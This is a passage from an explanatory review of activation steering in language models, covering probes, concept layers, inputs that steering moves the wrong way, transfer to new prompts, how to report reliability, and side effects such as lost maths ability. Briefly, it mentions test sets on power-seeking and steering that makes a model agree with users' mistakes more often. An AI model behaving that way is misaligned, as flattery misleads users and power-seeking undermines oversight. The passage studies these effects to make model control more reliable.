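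Part of the gap may come from the detection test. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, almost as good as the best methods. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma model wrote most of those that didn't. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting GPT-4o mini's style, and steering Gemma toward that style wouldn't make it write about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

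A probe can also detect the right attribute with a direction that is wrong for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is formality plus text length, and the second is length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives formality exactly, so a probe might learn a direction proportional to (1, −1). But if the formal and informal examples are equally long on average, their averages differ only in the first number, and the difference in means points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second number, which represents length. This may help explain why difference in means steers better than the probe although the two detect equally well.

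A steering vector can also perform poorly when it is trained to change the model's output rather than to classify. Wu and colleagues trained the supervised steering vector this way, and it had the lowest steering score of all.

### Testing interpretability methods by intervening

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap on easier targets. They trained probes for ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, using 200 pairs of sentences in total. Every probe classified its training and test sentences perfectly, but steering with the probes worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental differences between the sentences.

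Bhalla and colleagues also tested SAEs and two methods that express an activation in terms of vocabulary tokens. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the conversion that the model normally uses after its last layer, which gives a score for every token. The tuned lens makes a learned adjustment first. Both lenses normally only read activations, so the researchers added a reverse step. To steer toward yoga, they raise the score for "yoga" above all the others and convert the scores back into an activation.

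Steering factors mean different things in these methods, so the comparison used the size of the change relative to the original activation. For example, a change of length 5 to an activation of length 10 has a relative size of 0.5.

The methods were tested on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8B, with 210 opening phrases such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". An intervention counted as a success if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model also rated each text for coherence, based on grammar, consistency and relevance to the opening. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text.

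The success and coherence scores have to be read together, because stronger interventions make the model mention the topic more often but eventually make it repeat itself endlessly. When coherence was kept within one point of the unsteered average, the logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent. SAEs, probes and steering vectors had a worse trade-off between success and coherence. Prompting the model to talk about the topic beat all of these methods.

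The success measure favours the lens methods because they directly raise the score of the word whose appearance counts as success. Their advantage was less consistent on three broader targets: religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The logit lens couldn't be used for French because no short list of tokens can represent a whole language. Prompting was still generally the best method.

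SAE interventions also steered the model in directions almost at right angles to those of the lens methods, even when both made the model mention the topic. A probe aligned with one direction would barely register successful steering along the other, so a nearly unchanged reading doesn't prove that steering failed.

### How concept layers work

A concept layer is meant to close the gap between reading and control, because the model uses the named units to produce its output. In the version of Llama3-8B that Sun and colleagues built, a final linear layer computes the logits from both the named and unnamed units. The model is trained mainly to make the named units match the labels of the training texts and to predict the next token.

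Setting a named unit has little effect if the unnamed units carry the same information, a problem known as leakage. To prevent it, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which acts as a probe, to predict the label from the unnamed units. At the same time, they trained the unnamed units to make the classifier spread its predictions evenly over all labels.

In the steerability test, the model wrote 100 tokens with no prompt, with the target unit turned up and the other named units turned off. A separate RoBERTa classifier then labelled each text's topic or sentiment, and the steerability score is the share of texts that received the target label. The test was repeated on a version of the model trained without the defence against leakage.

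| Dataset | Labels | Detection accuracy, with defence | Detection accuracy, without | Steerability, with defence | Steerability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Yelp | 2 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The defence barely affected how accurately the units detected their labels, but it greatly affected steering. On DBpedia, the model without the defence classified 99 per cent of texts correctly but produced the requested category only 21 per cent of the time. A named unit that detects its label accurately is therefore no better evidence of control than an accurate probe.

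Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the defence as close to random. That is fair for SST2, where random texts would score about 0.5, but DBpedia has 14 equally common labels, so chance there is only 0.07. The number of labels also affects comparisons between datasets. A score of 0.82 on SST2 is 64 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score, while 0.76 on DBpedia is 74 per cent of the way, so the lower score is arguably the better result.

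### When the units are right and the text is wrong

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) showed that optimising a concept layer's own readings can fail badly. Its models write restaurant reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, cuisine, tense and a writing style that the dataset labels male or female. Each attribute has a code of 32 numbers instead of a single unit. A classifier inside the model reads the attribute from its code, and another component uses the codes to adjust activations throughout the model.

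A user who wants a positive review in the past tense has to supply suitable codes. One approach is to adjust the codes until the internal classifiers predict the requested attributes. Bing and Shao achieved this with 50 optimisation steps. But when separate classifiers graded the resulting text, average accuracy over the four attributes was only 41 to 47 per cent on four base models, compared with about 42.5 per cent for chance. Much of the text was repetitive or unrelated to restaurants.

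The optimised codes were unlike any used in training. By one measure of distance from the training codes, they scored 3.3 to 3.7, while codes from real reviews scored about 1. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the optimised codes caused changes up to 85 times as large as the activations. Penalising distance from the training data raised accuracy to 57 per cent on GPT-2 and 53 per cent on Llama, which supports the explanation that this distance had lowered accuracy.

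Bing and Shao used a simpler approach, training a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. With the same models, accuracy rose to between 55 and 76 per cent, even though the combination they tested was absent from training.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested the optimised codes on familiar combinations. On another split of the data, they tested both on the same unfamiliar combinations. The optimised codes scored 48 to 53 per cent, a little above chance, and the average codes scored 56 to 70 per cent. The gap is smaller but still clear, and the internal classifiers' predictions would not have revealed it.

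### Concept layers with larger vocabularies

Steerling-8B has over 33,000 named concepts, compared with at most 14 in the text generators that Sun and colleagues built, but it has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Madsen and colleagues split each activation into three parts that sum exactly to the original: named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder that neither explains. The final step is linear, so every logit splits into the same three parts.

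Concept contribution is the share of a logit's total magnitude that comes from concepts. If the named concepts add 3 to the logit of "Dear", the unnamed ones add 5 and the remainder subtracts 1, the concept contribution is (3 + 5)/(3 + 5 + 1), or 0.89. Steerling-8B's average is 0.876. This includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean people can understand 88 per cent of each prediction.

Madsen and colleagues also report that a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) "did not steer reliably", even though concept contribution had risen from 0.62 to 0.85 during the main training run and most other measurements looked good. One internal measurement did show a warning sign, which was that the named and unnamed concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. They also blame the lack of steering during training, because the model had learned to predict text through its concepts but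 had never had to respond to someone changing them.

*Concept Layers* describes a way to add named units to an existing model. The researchers run each concept's name through the first part of the model and use the resulting activation as that concept's direction. The layer measures how closely a text's activation matches each direction, then converts these scores back into an activation. This process loses some information, so they retrain the later layers to imitate the original model.

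The test used a small model that turns sentences into lists of 384 numbers for tasks such as classification, and does not generate text. With 100 concepts, accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original 90.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the layer does little damage, but weak evidence that the concept names are meaningful. The later layers can use any information in the 100 scores, whatever the concepts are called, and one automatically selected list includes "Kite festivals" and "Sugar museums".

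To test control, the researchers turned down the "Economy" unit so that complaints about prices would count for less. Some reviews then switched from a negative to a positive classification, including one about a $60 burger dinner. The researchers give a few examples but no success rate.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier and counted the results. After they disabled its "Overpriced" unit, its predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79 per cent of those reviews as complaints about prices. To interpret that figure, we'd also need to know how common such complaints are among all negative reviews. If the rate were 70 per cent, the unit would be much less specific than it seems.

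### Can concept layers be compared with steering vectors?

The test Sun and colleagues ran on Yelp has little in common with *AxBench*, so their score of 0.95 is not directly comparable to the 0.239 out of 2 for difference in means in *AxBench*.

| Study | Models | Targets | Text scored | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama3-8B, trained further on each dataset | 2 to 14 labels | 100 tokens with no prompt | Classifier finds the target label |
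| Bing and Shao | Four models, up to 1.5 billion weights | Combinations of four attributes | Restaurant reviews | Classifier accuracy for each attribute |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Four existing models | Ten words and three broader targets | 30 tokens after an opening phrase | Target appears, with a separate coherence rating |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 500 concepts | Replies to instructions | Combined grade for concept, instruction and fluency |

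A model trained on Yelp reviews already tends to write Yelp reviews, so in Sun's test the named unit only has to determine whether they are positive or negative. The model doesn't also have to answer a request. In *AxBench*, the method has to work an arbitrary concept into the answer to an unrelated request, and a response that ignores the request scores zero.

A fairer test would apply a prompt or a difference-in-means vector to the same Yelp-trained model. Sun and colleagues don't report a steerability score for their ordinary fine-tuned Llama, so we can't tell how much of the 0.95 comes from the concept layer. Bing and Shao compared their own concept layer with Sun's on Yelp, using the same base model and classifier for both, and scored 0.964 against 0.95. That comparison didn't include a steering vector.

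Another limitation is that a concept layer can steer only the concepts in its fixed vocabulary. Researchers can build a steering vector for any concept they have enough examples of, but a layer with units for sport and business news has no unit to set for the Golden Gate Bridge. Testing only the concepts in the layer's vocabulary hides this, but counting every missing concept as a failure reveals little about how well the existing units work.

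*Steerable by Design* tries to avoid this problem with MANCELLE-3B, a model with 844 named units that users can combine to describe new targets. The researchers first chose units whose descriptions resembled the target's. The resulting combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with one fitted to example texts. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41 on new concepts. Even in a model built for steering, a unit's description can be a poor guide to whether a target requires that unit.

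MANCELLE-3B's training also guards against a different kind of leakage, in which a model infers the topic from the preceding text instead of using its units. The researchers joined segments from different documents, so the preceding text was often a poor predictor of what came next and the units were more useful.

The researchers report stronger steering with MANCELLE-3B than with prompts or steering vectors on Pythia-2.8B, and steering competitive with that of Qwen2.5-3B. Those models differ from MANCELLE-3B in training data as well as design, so the researchers also compared a smaller version, with 400 million weights, to an ordinary model of the same size trained by the same recipe. The version with named units was easier to steer, which is better evidence that the units themselves help.

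## Does steering work on each input and in new settings?

A steering vector can work well on average and still have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Its effect can be measured as a slope, which is the rise in the logit difference for each unit of the steering factor. Suppose the slope is 3 on half the test questions and −1 on the other half. The vector makes the target answer less likely on half the questions, yet the mean slope of 1 suggests moderate success.

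### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues showed that this often happens with real steering vectors. They tested 40 multiple-choice datasets on two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets cover personality, political and moral views, or behaviours related to AI risk, such as power-seeking. They fitted a slope to each question separately instead of averaging over the questions first. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

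On several datasets, nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable. The distribution of slopes also differed between datasets. The slopes formed one cluster around a clearly positive value on a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, but two separate clusters on one about preferring immediate rewards. In some datasets with two clusters, the slopes in one cluster were negative.

The share of anti-steerable inputs is hard to interpret without the size of the effects. A vector with no systematic effect would shift some answers slightly up and others slightly down, so about half the inputs would count as anti-steerable. The vector with slopes of 3 and −1 also has a share of about half, but its effects are strong.

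The labels on the answers explain some of the failures. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the target answer, which should have kept the vectors from simply favouring one letter, but the average slope still often depended on the letter. Steering toward accepting a neutral goal worked better when the target answer was B, while steering toward one kind of self-awareness worked better when it was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes".

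This kind of bias could produce the slopes in the opening example. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the target behaviour and 2 in favour of answer B. The total effect is 3 when the target answer is B and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is A. A test with equal numbers of A and B targets correctly gives an average of 1 for the behaviour, but the vector still steers the model away from the behaviour whenever the target answer is A.

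Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which is present with and without steering and so doesn't affect the slope. Correcting that preference therefore wouldn't remove steerability bias. The labels explained much of the variation in slopes on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others. Free text has no answer labels, so some of this unreliability may be specific to multiple-choice tests.

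### How common is the problem?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. They compared the logit difference for each input x with and without steering, usually at a factor of 1:

Δm(x) = m(x) with steering − m(x) without steering

They measure unreliability as P(Δm < 0), the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included an instruction or five worked examples, and used 500 test inputs per dataset. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the results for the easiest and hardest datasets. The ranges in the table cover the seven kinds of training prompt.

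| Datasets | Mean change in logit difference | Inputs moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every kind of prompt | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some kinds of prompt | About half |

Even on the datasets where steering worked best, it had the opposite of the intended effect on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of inputs. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

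These figures count every movement in the wrong direction equally. A fall in the logit difference from 3 to 2.9 counts the same as a fall from 3 to −3, although only the second changes the model's preferred answer. The share of anti-steerable inputs therefore doesn't measure how often steering switches the model's preference away from the intended answer.

Anti-steerability doesn't seem to be a fixed property of an input either. Braun compared vectors for the same behaviour built from different kinds of prompt. Many of the correlations between their average effects across datasets were above 0.8, but the correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed, and some were negative. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour.

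Other researchers have found similar rates. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Steering with a factor of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. On each of five datasets, the best available vector moved 65.7 to 77.1 per cent of inputs in the intended direction. For four of them, that vector came from a different dataset, and one of these four vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.42 with the target dataset's own vector. This suggests that moving most inputs in the intended direction is weak evidence that a vector represents the intended behaviour.

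Some vectors backfire much more consistently. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added to the model. These vectors are easier to fix, because subtracting them promotes the concept. Changing the sign doesn't help when a vector works on half the inputs and backfires on the other half, because it only swaps the two groups.

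### Do steering vectors work with new prompts?

People often use a steering vector with instructions that differ from the ones they built it with. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You are politically liberal", to the system prompt or the user's message. They then built vectors with one kind of prompt and tested them with another.

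Their measure of transfer is relative steerability. If vector v_A comes from prompts of type A and v_B from prompts of type B, then:

relative steerability = (slope of v_A on prompts B) / (slope of v_B on prompts B)

A score of 1 means the imported vector works as well as one built for the new prompts. Tan and colleagues first scaled the vectors to the same length to keep the comparison fair.

Suppose a vector for formality has a slope of 1.0 with the ordinary system prompt and 0.6 with a new one. A vector built with the new prompt has a slope of 0.8 under that prompt. Relative steerability is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and retention, the share of the original effect that survives, is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. Retention is lower because the new prompt makes the model harder to steer, even with a vector built with that prompt.

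A high relative steerability can be meaningless when both slopes are small. Slopes of 0.05 and 0.02 give a score of 2.5, although neither vector has much effect. Tan and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the vector built for the new prompts had a slope below 0.25.

Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked well with the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of slopes was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, especially for Qwen. The correlation doesn't capture this drop, because it would be 1 even if every slope fell by half.

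Relative steerability tended to be lower when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two kinds of prompt, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). People often want to steer a model away from its normal behaviour, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that vectors transfer less well in such cases.

### Which behaviours are easy to steer?

The dataset seems to matter more than the model. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by slope for Llama and for Qwen, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.769, although the models differ in size, design and training data. Later researchers therefore looked for properties of the training activations that could predict whether a vector would work.

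Braun and colleagues found two such properties. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each training pair's difference in activations, where the vector is the average of those differences. For example, differences of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an average that points along (1, 1), and their agreement is 0.99. Differences of (5, 1) and (−3, 1) have an average in the same direction, but their agreement is only 0.19 because the second difference points away from the vector.

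Separability is the distance between the two groups' average activations along the steering direction, divided by the groups' typical spread. The groups were clearly apart on datasets that were easy to steer and overlapped on harder ones. Braun found that even when they overlapped, they could still be separated along a different direction chosen for that purpose. The model's activations therefore contained information about the behaviour, but the steering vector didn't isolate it well.

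Higher agreement and separability predicted a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs. These measures predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer, but not which training prompts would give the best vector. Training prompts with instructions or worked examples produced higher agreement than the standard ones, but their vectors didn't steer better overall. The shared instruction may have made the differences more alike without making them represent the behaviour better.

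*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this work to six newer models. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector. For the vector (3, 4) from the earlier toy model, ‖v‖² is 25. If the activations of formal sentences have a total variance of 10 and those of colloquial sentences 15, SNR is 25/(10 + 15) = 1.

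SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between datasets, and the same when they instead removed average differences between layers. In an artificial test with a known true direction, SNR was high when the vector pointed close to that direction, which supports the idea that a high SNR indicates a vector close to the right direction.

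Part of the correlation may be due to vector length, though, because SNR increases with length, and so does the slope if the vectors keep their original lengths. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because directional agreement doesn't depend on it in this way and its correlations with the slope were almost as high, between 0.63 and 0.82 for the six models.

The study also predicts only the average slope, not the share of inputs that move the wrong way. The evidence that these properties predict such anti-steerable inputs comes from Braun's experiments on one older model.

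Other predictors help choose where or how strongly to steer. Pinto cites Billa's (2026) finding that vectors work less well at layers very sensitive to small disturbances, with a correlation of −0.706 across 26 layers from five model families. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether measurements taken before steering can predict how large a steering factor an SAE feature needs.

### Predicting success for a single answer

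*When is Your LLM Steerable?* predicts steering outcomes for individual free-text answers. The researchers steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe directions at 18. GPT-5-nano labelled each of the resulting 1.4 million answers as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). The researchers excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

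Overall success rates were only 11 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and method. These rates seem to include every steering strength tested, many of them too weak or too strong, and so to understate what a well-chosen strength can achieve. Differences between concepts are more informative. Steering with difference-in-means vectors succeeded 9 to 12 per cent of the time for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, compared with 21 to 30 per cent for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

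The best strength varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths. One response is to calculate a separate strength for each activation, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does. Among methods that steer at one layer, this produced the target traits significantly better than a constant strength on every model tested.

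The predictor in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* generates a few tokens with the steered model, runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations. A classifier built from many decision trees then uses the comparison to predict one of the three labels. The first two tokens provided over 75 per cent of the useful information, as measured by feature importance.

With difference-in-means vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on concepts from its training and 0.72 on 30 new ones. With probe directions, it scored 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so it can hide a weak score on one of them. The classifier detects damaged text more reliably than it identifies successful steering. It recognised 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered answers but mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successful ones for under-steered.

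The researchers also used the classifier to choose a strength for each prompt. The classifier ranked the available strengths, and the model wrote full answers at up to 20 of them until the judge accepted an answer. This achieved about 98 per cent of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. It also succeeded much more often than using the strength that had worked best for the concept on the training prompts.

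However, repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose steering never works on a certain prompt, but the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of failures. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success after 20 attempts would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Regrading the selected answers with a different judge would help show how much these errors affect the results.

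### Do prompting and fine-tuning face the same test?

Researchers seldom apply the same test to prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for example, compares prompts with steering vectors by their average trait scores, which can't show how often either method backfires. Chang and colleagues report the spread of steering errors for several kinds of prompt, but these errors are distances from a target, so their spread doesn't show how many texts moved away from it.

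*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of prompting. It uses 541 requests for which a program can check the response, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, each with ten similar versions. Some versions rephrase the request, some add an instruction, and some change a requirement slightly, for example to "around 450 words". The paper's score, reliable@10, counts a request as successful only if the model satisfies all ten versions.

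GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models tested. It satisfied 95.9 per cent of the original requests, but it passed all ten versions of a request (reliable@10) only about 78 per cent of the time, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent. If its failures had been independent and every version equally hard, it would have passed all ten only 66 per cent of the time (0.959¹⁰). The higher actual figure suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain requests. Models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-27B came 17th on the original requests and 7th on reliable@10.

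This test shows that prompts can be unreliable, but it has no unsteered baseline, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt changes the output. A model that writes 380 words when asked for at least 400 fails, even if it would have written only 200 without the instruction. In this example, an input would be anti-steerable if the instruction made the answer shorter. Researchers could look for anti-steerable inputs by applying Tan and colleagues' method to prompts, comparing the logit difference on each question with and without a sentence such as "You are politically liberal".

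For fine-tuning, the nearest equivalent is a negative flip, an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this definition:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

Suppose an old model solves 200 of 500 problems. A new model solves 220, but fails on 24 that the old one solved. Accuracy has risen by 4 percentage points, while the negative flip rate is 24/200, or 12 per cent.

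Sheng and Lu studied six updates to open models. In the five updates between models of comparable ability, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 17 to 40 problems that its predecessor had solved, out of the 121 to 296 its predecessor had solved in total. No single signal reliably predicted these failures across tasks and updates.

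This test differs from the one for steering vectors because a negative flip requires a correct answer to become wrong, whereas any fall in the logit difference makes an input anti-steerable. New versions of a model can also differ in more than their fine-tuning. Sheng and Lu suggest extending the method to changes in system prompts, which would allow prompting to be tested in the same way.

Researchers have found that steering vectors move about a third of inputs the wrong way, but they have examined prompting and fine-tuning less closely, so this finding is not evidence that those methods are more reliable.

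### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning results can also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a small model that turns questions into database queries scored between 0.698 and 0.712 after full fine-tuning with three seeds. With LoRA at rank 2, it scored 0.386, 0.278 and 0.276. Rank 4 had a higher average, but one of its three runs also scored 0.386, so comparing one run at each rank could have shown no difference.

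A single seed can also create an apparent trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate with one seed varied between 3.5 and 4.9 per cent and seemed to improve with more training data. Across three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4 per cent at every training set size.

Fine-tuning runs with similar overall scores can disagree on individual inputs. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, five times, each with a different random seed. On one reasoning test, accuracy averaged 73.2 per cent, but pairs of runs gave the same answer on only 67.6 per cent of questions. On a larger dataset, accuracy averaged 94.5 per cent and pairs of runs agreed on 96.8 per cent of answers.

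Steering vectors also depend on which training examples happen to be chosen. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors for the same behaviour were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. More examples make the vector stable, but it still steers the model the wrong way on many inputs.

### What should a reliability report contain?

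No single number can replace the average. The table shows three hypothetical vectors, each with a mean slope of 1 across ten inputs.

| Slopes on ten inputs | Moved the wrong way | Standard deviation | Worst slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Five of 3, five of −1 | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Nine of 2, one of −8 | 10% | 3 | −8 |

The second vector fails more often than the third but much less severely. Which is worse depends on the use, since occasional severe failures might be tolerable in a tool that suggests drafts but not in one that screens medical questions.

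A useful report would include at least five things:

- The share of inputs moved the wrong way, with the number tested. If none of 500 inputs moves the wrong way, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
- The spread of the effects, preferably as a chart, because a standard deviation can't distinguish one wide group from two separate clusters.
- The worst case, together with a less extreme figure such as the slope that 95 per cent of inputs exceed. The worst result tends to get worse as researchers test more inputs, so it isn't comparable between tests of different sizes.
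- The variation across random seeds, including how often the same input changes from success to failure. For steering vectors, this means drawing new training examples as well as generating new answers.
- Results on prompts that played no part in choosing the vector, layer, factor or wording. Some should have different system prompts, because new questions in the same format test only the easier kind of transfer.

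## What else changes when a model is steered?

A steering vector that makes every email more formal, on new prompts as well as familiar ones, can still change other things about the model. These side effects come in three kinds:

- The language gets worse. The email repeats itself or falls apart into fragments.
- The model loses an ability. The email reads well, but it splits a £120 restaurant bill among four friends and arrives at £40 each.
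- The model's behaviour changes in an unrelated way. The email is formal and correct, but the model now agrees with users' mistakes more often.

A fluency grade detects only the first kind, since a wrong sum can be as fluent as a right one. The third kind may not show in any single text, because an unsteered model also agrees with some mistakes. To find it, researchers have to compare the steered and unsteered models' answers to questions that test for it.

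### Lost ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the second and third kinds. The company steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, using nine steering factors from −20 to 20. It measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and a test on medical research. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it.

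Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, greatly reduced models' accuracy. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates texts with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them and calculates a value for each feature. Sprejer and colleagues steered two Llama models toward 14 behaviours while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-4o mini graded that reasoning for the target behaviour and for coherence.

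| Model | Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
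| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The loss varied greatly between behaviours. The smaller model still answered 60.8 per cent of questions correctly when Sprejer and colleagues steered it to be concise, but only 24.7 per cent when they steered it to be educational, about what guessing among four options would give.

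Some of this loss in accuracy comes from incoherent output. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it didn't mark its final answer in the required way, and responses without this marking were often incoherent. The accuracy score therefore doesn't separate wrong answers from failures to answer properly.

Coherence is a poor substitute for a test of accuracy. Although 70 to 90 per cent of the most coherent responses were correct, compared with 30 to 35 per cent of the least coherent, the correlation between coherence and correctness across individual responses was only about 0.30. Coherence therefore accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was correct.

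Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best overall balance. Prompting did not reduce accuracy or coherence, but it also had little effect on the target behaviour. On the larger model, it raised the behaviour score by 0.02, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. A method that barely changes the target behaviour is unlikely to change much else. A fairer comparison would weaken Auto Steer until it changed behaviour only as much as the prompt did, then compare accuracy.

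### Protecting some abilities but not others

To limit the damage, *How Far Can You Steer?* chooses the steering factor with the largest effect on the target behaviour, provided that accuracy on three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) falls by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applies to the lower end of the confidence interval. If accuracy falls by 1 point and the interval extends to a fall of 2.5, the factor meets the 3-point limit but not the 1-point limit.

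The study covers four models, seven behaviours and two directions, or 56 combinations. With a 1-point budget, 32 of them allowed no steering. Of the other 24, only nine both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on new questions. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 met both conditions, and with a 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did. Some of the failures at 1 point may reflect measurement uncertainty rather than real damage, since 1,500 questions aren't enough to reliably rule out such a small loss.

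The 3-point budget didn't cover maths ability, and the settings chosen with it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 questions, so the average fall was six or seven answers, and the fall was too large to be explained by chance in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The average is stronger evidence than any single result, but all the combinations were tested on the same 64 questions, so their results aren't independent.

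The same settings raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63 per cent, which means they became slightly worse at predicting ordinary writing. For example, a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 10.7. No one would have expected a 10-point fall in maths from this small change or from the three protected tests.

### Changes in unrelated behaviour

Anthropic also found changes in unrelated behaviour, even inside the sweet spot. As the steering factor for a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 points.

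This was hard to predict from the labels, which describe the texts in which a feature is active and may not match what happens when someone turns the feature up. Some broad effects were welcome, however. Two features, labelled as neutrality and multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard bias test. Anthropic studied only 29 of the millions of features in the model, so these examples show that such effects exist but not how common they are.

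### A benchmark for side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these changes more systematically, using 18 datasets that cover nine "safety perspectives". Two of these are kinds of bias, and two are kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts). The others are:

- refusal of harmful requests
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy, treating itself as human and trying to keep the user talking
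- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and distorting what a user wrote
- normative judgment, which covers moral dilemmas and political views

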